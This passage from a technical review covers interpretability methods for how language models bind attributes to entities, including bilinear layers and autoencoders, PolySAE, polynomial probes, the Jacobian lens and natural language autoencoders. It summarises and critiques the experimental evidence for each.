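No published study of language models seems to have tried Wattenberg and Viégas's proposal to train dictionaries on token differences. The closest methods are temporal SAEs, which, according to *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), encourage adjacent tokens to have similar codes but still reconstruct one token at a time, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, which carries part of each code over from the previous token. Both methods favour what neighbouring tokens have in common, but a relation between Alice and Paris would have to appear in how they differ. Jermyn and colleagues found many transcoder features that add the current token and subtract the previous one, but they don't know what these features are for.

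There is also a reason to expect limited results from differences. Adding up the differences for the correct pairs gives the same total as for the wrong ones:

$$(x_{\text{Alice}} - x_{\text{Paris}}) + (x_{\text{Bob}} - x_{\text{London}}) = (x_{\text{Alice}} - x_{\text{London}}) + (x_{\text{Bob}} - x_{\text{Paris}})$$

A purely linear reading of the differences therefore can't score both correct pairs above both wrong ones. An SAE's encoder has a threshold and could do better. So could a squared distance, like the one that recovers parse trees from BERT:

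$$\lVert Mx - My \rVert^2 = \lVert Mx \rVert^2 + \lVert My \rVert^2 - 2\,x^\top M^\top M\, y$$

Only the last term depends on both tokens together, and it has the same form as an attention score.

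## Dictionaries and probes that multiply features

An attention score can detect a pairing because it multiplies the vectors of two tokens. Some recent dictionaries and probes also use multiplication, but within a single activation. Most of their designers wanted to capture meanings that can't be found by adding the meanings of the parts, such as that of a brand name made of two ordinary words. Multiplication may also show which attribute belongs to which entity, depending on what a method multiplies and when.

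### What a product adds to a sum

Suppose an activation describes two objects and has a slot for each. It then has separate directions for "red in slot 1" and "red in slot 2", and likewise for blue, circle and square, which makes eight directions. The model may store the objects in either order, so each pairing has two possible activations:

| Slot 1 | Slot 2 | (red anywhere) × (square anywhere) | red × square within a slot, summed over slots |
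|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | blue square | 1 | 0 |
| blue square | red circle | 1 | 0 |
| red square | blue circle | 1 | 1 |
| blue circle | red square | 1 | 1 |

We want a score that is high when the scene contains a red square. A sum of separate effects gives each of the eight directions a weight and adds up the weights of the active ones. The first two rows together use every weight exactly once, and so do the last two, so both pairs have the same total score whatever the weights are. A sum therefore can't score both scenes with a red square above both scenes without one.

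A product can. Let $r_k$ and $s_k$ be 1 if slot $k$ contains red and square. The last column of the table is $r_1 s_1 + r_2 s_2$, which separates the scenes perfectly. The column before it fails because it adds up the slots first and multiplies afterwards:

$$(r_1 + r_2)(s_1 + s_2) = r_1 s_1 + r_2 s_2 + r_1 s_2 + r_2 s_1$$

The last two terms combine the "red" feature of one object with the "square" feature of the other. A method that multiplies features can therefore still lose track of which attribute belongs to which object if it merges the objects before multiplying.

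An ordinary SAE can imitate the product with a threshold. For example, a latent that adds $r_1$ and $s_1$ and subtracts 1 is active only when both are present. But this takes one latent for every combination in every slot, or 128 latents for 8 colours, 8 shapes and 2 slots, while products could reuse 32 directions. Products also helped Huang and colleagues, whose quadratic probes extracted far more pairing information from crowded pictures than their linear probes did.

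### Bilinear layers

Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feedforward part, which works on one position at a time. In many current models, this part multiplies two linear functions of its input, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied networks without the nonlinear function:

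$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Entry $a$ of the result is

$$g(x)_a = (w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^\top (w_a v_a^\top)\, x$$

so each output has its own table of weights, with one weight for every pair of inputs. Stacking these tables gives a three-way array, or third-order tensor, which describes the layer completely. The cost of the simpler layer is small. Pearce and colleagues found that language models with bilinear layers reached the same loss as ordinary ones in the same training time, and a marginally worse loss on the same amount of data.

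The tensor lets researchers analyse the layer without running it on any text. They choose an output direction, such as the encoder direction of an SAE latent, and add up the tables with the corresponding weights. This gives one table $Q$, whose eigenvectors $e_i$ are perpendicular directions that contribute separately:

$$x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (e_i \cdot x)^2$$

For a simple product of two features, this becomes

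$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

If only one feature is active, the two terms cancel. If both are active with strength 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. A logical AND therefore appears in the weights as one positive and one negative eigenvalue of the same size.

Pearce and colleagues found almost this pattern in a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories. One latent activated on words such as "not" and made "good", "safe" and similar words more likely to come next. It needed both a negation feature and a feature that promotes negative words. The two largest eigenvalues by magnitude were 0.62 and −0.66, and their eigenvectors alone predicted the latent's strength with a correlation of 0.66. The researchers picked this circuit by hand, but a broader test on three language models with 6 to 16 layers suggests that it isn't unusual. A single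 eigenvector predicted the strength of active latents with an average correlation of about 0.65, and for most latents two eigenvectors exceeded 0.75.

The intervention results come from image classifiers. Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to compute a faint pattern that makes a handwritten-digit classifier mistake other digits for a 3. They did this without any training and without running the network, and the pattern reduced accuracy much more than random rearrangements of the same pixels did.

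In a bilinear layer, the same vector $x$ is on both sides of $Q$, so only the sum of the dog–cat and cat–dog weights affects the output. Given plain features for "dog" and "cat", the layer therefore can't compute which animal chased the other. It would need features that already include the role, such as "dog as chaser". An attention score multiplies the vectors of two different tokens, so it can treat the two orders differently.

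### Products in the encoder

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, turned this mathematics into a dictionary. Their autoencoder rebuilds the table $xx^\top$, which contains every product of two entries of the activation, instead of the activation itself. Each latent has a table of weights $W_i$ and the strength

$$z_i = x^\top W_i\, x$$

The full table would have a million entries for an activation with 1,000 dimensions, but an algebraic shortcut makes it possible to compute the loss without writing the table out. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, describes latents that, unlike ordinary ones, can be negative, have no sharp threshold and respond identically to $x$ and $-x$.

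Dooms and colleagues compared three versions on Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. In the strictest version, each latent is the square of one projection, $(w_i \cdot x)^2$. In the second, each latent is a sparse mixture of such squares, and in the third, $W_i$ is unrestricted. In every layer they tested, the third version had the lowest reconstruction error and the first had the highest. Of the two versions with lower error, the mixtures are easier to interpret, since about five dimensions capture most of them well. For example, one mixture's sign at the word "in" depends on whether a time or a place comes next.

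However, the individual latents are unstable. When two autoencoders differed only in how strongly training favoured sparsity, their latents agreed by 15–50%, although their overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity levels. This is a reason to hesitate before treating a single latent as a unit of the model. Dooms and colleagues leave interventions to future work, so nobody knows yet whether the model uses what these latents describe.

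Still, this design is the most promising one here for binding, because it multiplies before it produces the latents. In the example with two slots, a single table $W$ could pair "red in slot 1" with "square in slot 1" and "red in slot 2" with "square in slot 2". The latent would then represent a red square in either slot, like the last column of the table. For this to work, the activation would have to encode which slot each feature is in. If it holds only the sum of the features, both pairings of color and shape have the same $x$ and hence the same $xx^\top$.

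Probes can multiply in the same way. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, added higher powers to a linear probe that flags harmful prompts:

$$s = w_0 + w \cdot x + \sum_{k=2}^{N} \sum_r \lambda_r^{(k)} \left(u_r^{(k)} \cdot x\right)^k$$

The terms with $k = 2$ cover pairs of activation entries, and those with $k = 3$ cover triples. Training adds one power at a time and keeps the earlier ones fixed, so a monitor can stop after the linear part if a prompt is clearly harmless or clearly harmful, and compute the higher terms only in doubtful cases. Oldfield and colleagues tested the method on four language models with up to 30 billion parameters. In some of them, the extra terms improved accuracy for particular kinds of harm by up to 10% over a linear probe.

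The probe's input $x$ is the average activation over all tokens of the prompt, so the entities are merged before the probe multiplies. If two features are each active at one token of a 100-token prompt, with strength 1, each has an average of 0.01. The product of these averages is 0.0001, whether the features were active at the same token or at different tokens. Multiplying at each token and then averaging would give 0.01 if the features were active at the same token and 0 if they were not. This change of order would be enough for the method to detect that two features coincide at a token, but a name and its attribute are usually at different tokens.

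### PolySAE: products in the decoder

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, multiply SAE latents instead of activation entries. They keep the ordinary encoder, so each latent still corresponds to one direction, but their decoder adds quadratic and cubic terms in the code $z$ to the usual linear one:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + C_1 U^\top z + \lambda_2\, C_2 \left(U_2^\top z\right)^{\odot 2} + \lambda_3\, C_3 \left(U_3^\top z\right)^{\odot 3}$$

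The powers apply entry by entry. The matrix $U$ has perpendicular columns of length 1, and $U_2$ and $U_3$ consist of its first few columns, typically 64. When $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are zero, the result is an ordinary SAE.

Squaring is what creates the pairs. If $u_i$ is the row of $U_2$ that belongs to latent $i$, then

$$\left(\sum_i z_i u_i\right)^{\odot 2} = \sum_i z_i^2\, (u_i \odot u_i) + 2\sum_{i<j} z_i z_j\, (u_i \odot u_j)$$

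so latents $i$ and $j$ together contribute the direction $C_2(u_i \odot u_j)$, with a strength proportional to $z_i z_j$. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 134 million pairs, and giving each its own direction would be hopeless. PolySAE makes all of them share 64 output directions, which adds only about 3% to the parameters of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. The price is that most pairs can't have directions of their own, as they would in a model that stores pairings by outer products.

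Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B, with 64 active latents per token and 300 to 500 million tokens of text. They compared PolySAEs with ordinary SAEs on each model under three sparsity rules. PolySAE's reconstruction error was higher in seven of the 12 comparisons, lower in three and the same in two. Replacing the original activations with either kind of reconstruction harmed the models' predictions about equally. Since PolySAE can do everything an ordinary SAE can, this suggests that products of features account for little of what ordinary SAEs miss.

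Single latents were better classifiers in PolySAE than in an ordinary SAE. Koromilas and colleagues tested how well the best latent identified a text's language, topic, sentiment and similar properties. The average F1 score rose by about 8 points, with gains of 12 points on GPT-2 Small but only 3 on Gemma, the largest model. Under the top-k rule, much of the gain disappears when the classifier can use five latents instead of one. PolySAE's lead on GPT-2 Small shrinks from 10.8 points to 2.4, and the ordinary SAE leads by 7 points on Gemma. PolySAE seems to concentrate information in fewer latents, and does not always make more of it available.

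What do the interactions represent? In the best-known example, latents for "star" and "coffee" are both active at "Starbucks", where the ordinary SAE had a latent for Apple and Google. Others combine "surgery" with "transgender", or "secret" with "WikiLeaks". To test whether such interactions merely reflect which latents often occur together, Koromilas and colleagues measured the strength of each interaction from the decoder's weights:

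$$B_{ij} = \lambda_2\, \lVert C_2 (u_i \odot u_j) \rVert$$

They then counted how often latents $i$ and $j$ were active at the same token. The weights had a correlation of only 0.06 with this count, whereas the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents had a correlation of 0.82 with the same kind of count. The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because covariance measures how latents vary together and so should correlate with co-occurrence. Random weights would also have a correlation near zero, so the 0.06 rules out the explanation that the weights simply reflect co-occurrence but doesn't support any other explanation.

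The evidence for meaningful interactions comes instead from GPT-4o-mini, which rated how well 70,000 interactions matched the concept that their two latents suggest. It gave 8,550 of them (12%) a score above 0.9. That share is hard to judge without a comparison with random pairs, because a language model can often find some connection between two words.

The steering experiment tests only the linear directions, not the products. To steer GPT-2 Small towards "Keystone", for example, Koromilas and colleagues added the linear directions $d_i + d_j$ of the latents for Canada and oil, without the interaction term. Across 27 such concepts and 324 prompts, this raised the target word in the model's ranking in 71% of cases and lowered it in only three. PolySAE's directions worked better than those of the ordinary SAE for 21 of the 27 concepts. This is good evidence that training with products leads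 to better linear directions. Testing the interactions would require adding $C_2(u_i \odot u_j)$ alone.

### Feature identity and feature integration

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that activations contain two kinds of information: which concepts are present, and how they combine. "Surprise" combined with "birthday" suggests joy, for example, while "surprise" combined with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. Claflin's model adds two parts to an SAE, a linear function of the latents and a factorization machine, which gives each latent $i$ a vector $v_i$ with 300 entries and computes

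$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(\sum_i z_i v_i\right)^{\odot 2} - \sum_i (z_i v_i)^{\odot 2}\right] = \sum_{i<j} z_i z_j\, (v_i \odot v_j)$$

These are the same pairwise products as in PolySAE, without the squares of single latents.

The test model was OpenLLaMA-3B, with an SAE of 50,000 latents, 1,024 of them active at a time. Training all parts together cut the reconstruction error by 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162, and the disturbance to the model's predictions by 51.9%. The linear part alone reduced the disturbance by 50.9% and the products alone by 8.6%, so adding the products to the linear part gained only one percentage point. The linear part's gain isn't evidence for interactions either. If the linear part uses the same latents as the SAE's decoder, the two could merge into one linear decoder, so the gain probably reflects better training or additional capacity.

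Claflin also tested whether the products affect the model's output. A second SAE, trained on the factorization machine's internal vectors, gave 7,500 "integration features". Claflin chose the one that responded most to a set of texts that were either formal or casual and either emotional or neutral, and fixed its strength at several values. The effect on the model's output scores for formal and emotional words was not additive (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). This is weak evidence because the feature was chosen from thousands, although a control feature showed no such effect. The integration features are also hard to interpret, since the texts that activated them most strongly mainly contained words like "that" or closing brackets.

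Formality and emotion describe a text as a whole, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can identify which person in the text is emotional. Claflin's idea of how concepts combine could cover that case, but the products can't be used to identify the person, for the same reason that PolySAE's products can't.

### How often joint effects depart from the sum

Even when a decoder adds up its latents, later layers of the model may multiply them. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much this affects the model's responses. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one token, removed random subsets of them while keeping the rest of the activation the same, and recorded the model's response. They fitted an additive model, in which each latent has one fixed effect, to these responses. Their main measure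 is the share of the variance in the responses that the best additive model leaves unexplained.

With two latents, we can work this out by hand. The interaction is the response to both, minus the responses to each alone, plus the response to neither:

$$\Delta = g(\text{both}) - g(\text{first}) - g(\text{second}) + g(\text{neither})$$

If all four cases are equally likely, the unexplained variance is $\Delta^2/16$. For a pure AND, where the response is 1 with both latents and 0 otherwise, $\Delta$ is 1 and the total variance is 3/16, so a third of it is unexplained. If the response is 0 with neither latent, 1 with only one and 3 with both, the unexplained share is only 5%, even though the joint effect is 50% larger than the sum of the separate effects. A small unexplained share therefore doesn't rule out an important interaction.

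Ma and colleagues tested 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, and the typical residual was above zero in all of them. So latents practically always interact, but often only a little. In the main comparison of three models on six behaviours, the additive model ranked new subsets of latents almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Including an effect for each pair of latents raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 cases. The latents were also closer to additive than random mixtures of the same directions, which had larger residuals in every case. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, for example, the residual was 0.02 for the latents and 0.12 for the mixtures.

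Steering was much less additive. Ma and colleagues added subsets of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured the effect on 1,400 exam questions. The additive model explained only about 36% of the variance, and the pairwise model about 61%. The separate effects of several latents are therefore a poor guide to their combined effect on steering, so it is worth testing the combination itself.

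One of the six behaviours, completing the sentence about Mary, John and the gift, comes close to a binding task. But finding that two latents interact doesn't show what the interaction does. The experiment also leaves the reconstruction error in the activation, so it can't affect any pairing information stored in that error. A sharper version would fit the pairwise effects separately for each text in a swapped pair. If the interaction between "Alice" and "Paris" were strong when Alice lives in Paris and disappeared when Bob does, it would track the pairing. If it were the same in both texts, it would only reflect how the two concepts generally combine.

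### Composing a meaning and assigning an attribute

In "Starbucks", two features combine into a meaning that neither has alone. The decoder's weights can store this meaning because it is roughly the same in every text. The weights stay fixed after training, but who lives where, or who has which job, changes from one text to the next.

Suppose one activation describes the facts that Alice is a surgeon and Bob is a banker, and the latents for both people and both jobs are active with strength 1. With people as rows and jobs as columns, the products of these latents form the first table below. The second shows the actual pairing, and the third the swapped one:

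$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

All four products are active, including Alice with banker and Bob with surgeon. With $n$ people and $n$ jobs, $n^2$ products are active, but only $n$ are correct. Multiplying one list of people by one list of jobs always gives a table of rank one, because every row is a multiple of the same row, whereas the table for either pairing has rank two. No choice of decoder weights can recover the correct pairing, because the swapped text has exactly the same products.

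This also undermines the original motivation for PolySAE. Koromilas and colleagues argue that an ordinary SAE can't distinguish "Starbucks" from a text in which "star" and "coffee" occur together. But PolySAE can't distinguish them from which latents are active either, because it adds its interaction whenever the "star" and "coffee" latents are both active at a token, for instance in a sentence about a film star who drinks coffee.

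Two exceptions are possible. The latents' strengths may encode the pairing, as in storage by relative magnitude, so the products for correct pairs differ from those for wrong pairs. Or the latents may already specify a slot, such as "Alice in slot 1" and "surgeon in slot 1". The list of active latents is then enough to show the pairing, and the product is just a convenient summary.

Composition can succeed without multiplying features when there is only one entity. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, trained a linear decoder on prompt representations from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. Each concept, such as blond hair or a gun, has its own block of ten numbers, which is the same in every prompt that mentions the concept. The training prompts left out some combinations, such as blond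 hair with blue eyes in certain settings. Swapping the brown-hair block with the blond-hair block still changed the hair colour in all of the more than 50 images the researchers inspected. Each prompt in their examples describes one girl. If a prompt described a blond girl and a brown-haired boy, both hair blocks would be active, and swapping the children's hair colours would leave the code unchanged. The relation latents of *AlignSAE* have a similar limitation. Swapping them changed GPT-2's answer as intended in 94.8% of cases, but the latent for city of birth is the same whether the question is about Alice or Bob.

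The main experiments on bilinear layers, bilinear autoencoders, polynomial classifiers, PolySAE and Claflin's model include no test in which two entities swap attributes. Researchers have tested products on real binding tasks only in simpler tools, including Huang and colleagues' quadratic probes for colours and shapes and Li and colleagues' quadratic probes for patches of the same object. Singal also tried simpler versions of Li and colleagues' probes, including a linear probe on the entry-by-entry product of two patch vectors. For text, the binding matrix in propositional probes and the query-key subspaces for objects in boxes multiply the vectors of two tokens. In most of these cases, the entities are still in separate vectors when they are multiplied.

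A dictionary for binding could follow the same principle and use a separate list of latents for each entity. If $p^{(k)}$ lists the people and $a^{(k)}$ the attributes in group $k$, the sum

$$\sum_k p^{(k)} \left(a^{(k)}\right)^\top$$

can have rank two or more, and it gives the correct table for Alice and Bob. The hard part is deciding which latents belong in which group, which is the binding problem again. For entities at different tokens, binding vectors could supply the groups. For several entities in one vector, the encoder would have to learn them, and a set of swapped pairs would show whether it had.

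## Readouts in words, and whether they keep roles apart

An SAE latent needs a label before anyone can interpret it, and a label such as "doctor" may not show whether the doctor treats someone or receives treatment. Two methods from 2026 turn an activation into language without this labelling step. The Jacobian lens produces a list of words, which has no grammar and so resembles a bag of features. Natural language autoencoders produce short passages of prose, which could in principle state who did what to whom.

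### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it goes on to do so. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect the model's later output. For each layer $\ell$ they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

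The derivative is a matrix that gives the effect of each entry of the residual vector at position $t$ on each entry of the final vector at $t$ or a later position. The average covers all such positions in a thousand prompts. In a single prompt, a direction may lead to the word "doctor" for reasons specific to that text, and averaging leaves only the effects that hold across contexts.

The model turns its final vector into a score for each token by multiplying it by a matrix $W_U$. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is therefore a direction $v_w$ for one token $w$. The simplest readout takes the inner product of an activation with every $v_w$ and lists the words with the highest scores. For a short inventory without near-duplicates, Gurnee and colleagues approximate the activation by a sparse sum:

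$$h \approx \sum_{w \in S} a_w v_w, \qquad a_w \geq 0$$

The set $S$ usually has at most 25 words. A search algorithm called gradient pursuit chooses the words and their strengths. The J-space is the set of all such sums, and an activation's J-space component is the part of it that the sum captures.

The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance of activations but strongly affects what the model reports. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's vector into its J-space component and the rest, then swapped the chosen item for another in one part at a time. Swapping the J-space components put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the vector.

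The sparse sum has the same form as an SAE's decoder, so its terms also have no fixed order. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that these concepts are present but not how they fit together. They think it's plausible that the model arranges such concepts into relations and roles, which the lens can't show.

The lens has a disadvantage compared with an SAE because it has exactly one direction per token, whereas an SAE can learn echo features, with a separate latent for each role. A direction for the doctor as the one who acts would make the model say "doctor" mainly in contexts that call for naming who acted, so averaging over unrelated prompts would probably dilute it. The role could still affect the strengths $a_w$, or add words such as "victim".

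### Sentences that cross role with word order

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the J-space component contains roles. They used Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last is trained to follow instructions, and on it they also tried the R-lens, a variant that computes the derivatives with a different backward pass to reduce error build-up. One passage describes the R-lens as having directions for relations instead of words, which would make it much more relevant to binding. But this doesn't fit their comparison, where the two lenses differ only in the backward pass.

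The sentences involve three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger. They come in families of four, which combine the target person's two possible roles, agent (who acts) or patient (who is acted on), with two possible positions, first or second. Each pair appears in four grammatical constructions, with 50 families for each combination of pair and construction, giving 2,400 sentences per model. In a worked example with a doctor and a lawyer, the model has to complete an answer to "Who treated someone?" The last column gives the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "doctor" to that of "lawyer".

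| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | Agent | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor | Agent | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | Patient | −2.38 |

The sign follows the role in both word orders. Using both orders is a good design because averaging over each role's two sentences removes any preference for the person who comes first.

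Dawlah and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the target's role from the activation at the end of the sentence, about three quarters of the way through each model. They kept the 16 strongest words for the J-space component and compared this component with a random 16-dimensional subspace. Chance is 0.5.

| Model | J-space component | Random subspace | Everything except the J-space component | Whole activation |
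|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.587 | 0.643 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.573 | 0.589 | 0.949 | 0.975 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.574 | 0.590 | 0.974 | 0.978 |

Removing the J-space component barely reduces the probe's performance, and the probe performs slightly worse on that component alone than on a random slice of the activation. In Qwen, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, such a slice holds only about 0.3% of the activation's squared length on average.

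The lens does pick up some grammar, as its strongest words on Gemma-3-27B-IT included "noun" and "Passive". But voice alone doesn't determine the role, since the doctor is the agent in one active and one passive sentence. A probe would need the product of two features, the voice and who comes first. Quadratic probes can compute such products, but on the J-space component at the target's own token they scored only 0.522 on Qwen and 0.449 on Gemma-3-12B.

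### How far the high scores reach

The scores near 0.98 come from probes tested on word pairs that were also in their training data. Such a probe may have learned only that the doctor acted and the nurse didn't, not how to identify agents in general. When Dawlah and colleagues held out a whole pair, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283 for the full residual stream and 0.320 for the J-space component, both well below chance.

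They attribute this reversal to the probing setup, which would be expected to cause problems at that position. The label is the target's role, but a sentence about a driver and a passenger does not indicate which of them the experimenters chose as the target, so a probe trained on doctors and teachers cannot be used to predict the label reliably.

The target's own token is a fairer place to test, because the activation there belongs to the person in question. On new pairs, probes scored 0.594–0.644 on the full stream, 0.575–0.713 on random subspaces and 0.510–0.524 on the J-space component. The J-space component again scored lowest, but all of these scores are low. On Qwen the random subspace beat the full stream, 0.713 to 0.594, although it can't contain more information than the stream it comes from. With only three word pairs, some of these differences probably reflect how easily each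 probe overfits. There is therefore fairly consistent evidence that the J-space component lacks roles, but only weak evidence that the rest of the stream has a general, linearly readable role.

### Steering the answer without changing the roles

The second experiment pushed the activation at the target's token along a fitted "role direction", towards either the agent or the patient role. This could make the model more likely to answer "doctor" regardless of the sentence, or it could change which person the model treats as the agent.

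In the worked example, the average log-odds are 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. A push that adds 1 to every value leaves the gap unchanged. A push that turned the doctor into an agent would mostly affect the sentences where the doctor is the patient, so the gap would shrink. The binding score is the average amount the gap shrinks when the experimenters push in each direction.

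The pushes moved Gemma-3-12B's log-odds by 0.94 towards agent and 0.99 towards patient, while a push in a random direction moved them by 0.01. The binding score was −0.014, compared with −0.031 for a control push along the direction of a person not in the sentence. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push moved the log-odds by 1.26 on average, with a binding score of −0.18, compared with −0.22 for the control. Qwen showed neither effect. The pushes therefore changed the two Gemma models' answers, but there was no sign that they changed the roles.

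The way Dawlah and colleagues fitted the direction makes this result less surprising. They averaged the gradient of the target's output score minus the other person's score. This is nearly the same calculation as subtracting the J-lens vector for "lawyer" from the one for "doctor", so it should give a direction for answering "doctor". They also tried the difference between average activations in the two roles, which is closer to a role direction, but it was too unstable to use at the end of the sentence.

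A check on the editing method also failed. Exchanging the lens components of two people should make the model name the other person, but the other person's probability rose by only 0.0001 to 0.0048 across the three models, far below the required 0.05. Gurnee and colleagues had made such exchanges at every token position, whereas Dawlah and colleagues edited a single layer and token. Dawlah and colleagues note that their edits may have been too weak to affect the binding.

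### Removing the lens directions

In the third experiment, Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions and asked the same question about roles. As a control, they asked which participant fits a professional cue, which requires the people but not their roles. The deficit is the share of the log-odds margin lost on the role question minus the share lost on the control question. These are the results at the target's token:

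| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Deficit | Deficit with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

Dawlah and colleagues count only the result for Gemma-3-27B-IT as positive. In that model, the deficit was similar for two versions of the J-lens and for the R-lens, and it disappeared when they made the same edit at the end of the sentence. They set aside the result for Gemma-3-12B because the two questions weren't equally easy for that model, which makes the comparison unreliable.

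The model with the positive result is both larger than Gemma-3-12B and the only instruction-tuned one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning. But the discounted Gemma-3-12B result may be a reason to doubt both explanations, because that model lost almost as much despite being smaller and not instruction-tuned. The difference could instead be between the Gemma models and Qwen.

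Damage to binding also doesn't prove that the removed directions contain roles. If they include "Passive" and "noun", removing them may remove grammatical information the model needs to work out the roles. That would explain how the J-space component of Gemma-3-27B-IT can matter for binding even though probes can't read the roles from it. A simple way to check would be to remove only the grammatical words, and then only the words for people.

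### Descriptions in prose

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the lens's list of words with prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short snippets about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads this explanation and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises

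$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where $\mathrm{AV}$ is the verbalizer, $\mathrm{AR}$ the reconstructor and $z$ the explanation. Activations have length 1.

Unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense, because models don't normally receive a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both copies a warm start by training them on descriptions, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a model would need to track at the end of a text snippet. This was enough to reconstruct 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for explanations that led to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor kept learning from the same explanations. A penalty for drifting from the warm-start style helped keep the text readable. The finished NLAs for three Claude models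 explained 60–80% of the variance.

The training objective doesn't require an explanation to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation.

Suppose the two texts "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" are equally common and their activations lie a distance $\delta$ apart. If an explanation leaves out the roles, the best reconstruction is the midpoint, with a squared error of $\delta^2/4$. If it includes roles that are right with probability $p$, the best reconstruction is a weighted average, with an expected error of $p(1-p)\delta^2$. The reward for mentioning the roles is the difference:

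$$\frac{\delta^2}{4} - p(1-p)\,\delta^2 = \delta^2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

If the activations have a cosine similarity of 0.98, $\delta^2$ is 0.04, and even perfect accuracy earns only 0.01. The verbalizer may gain more by using its limited space for the topic or the latest word. The formula is also symmetric, so a verbalizer that always reversed the roles ($p = 0$) would earn as much as one that always got them right ($p = 1$), if the reconstructor learned to reverse them back. The warm start makes this unlikely, since both copies begin with ordinary English, but the reward doesn't rule it out.

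Shared identifiers are harder still. If the markers on "Alice" and "Paris" have random values in each text, the sentence "Paris belongs with Alice" doesn't specify those values, so it doesn't help to reconstruct the marker at "Paris". The verbalizer also receives only one activation, so it can't compare the two markers.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, partly removed this limit on Qwen3-8B by adding activations from other layers and a weighted average of earlier positions. The earlier positions helped the NLA identify a text's historical period but made little difference elsewhere. The reconstructor still had to recover only one activation from one layer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the NLA may therefore omit information from other positions when it doesn't help reconstruct that activation.

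### Are the roles right, or just fluent?

No published study seems to have tested NLAs on sentences that differ only in who has which role. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It explains its measure with the sentences about Alice, Bob and the book, but the experiment uses 658 pairs of similarly worded texts, each with a question that the two texts answer differently. A language model answered each question from the explanation alone, choosing between two options.

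Without an explanation, this judge was at chance. With the right explanation, late in training, it gave the correct answer a probability of about 68–82%, depending on the model under study, up from 60–67% after the warm start. With the explanation of the other text, that probability fell to about 8–20%. (These are geometric means, converted from the reported log-probabilities.) So NLA explanations distinguish between similar texts, and training improves this. But many of the pairs may differ in a name, a tense or a sentiment, so an explanation could help the judge choose correctly without getting any roles right.

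However, the study also found that in the four NLAs Anthropic released for open models, 76–93% of the claims about the text were unsupported or false. In one source text, Jonn Hart is a stage name and the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation correctly conveys the relation, that a real name follows, but fills it with "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names.

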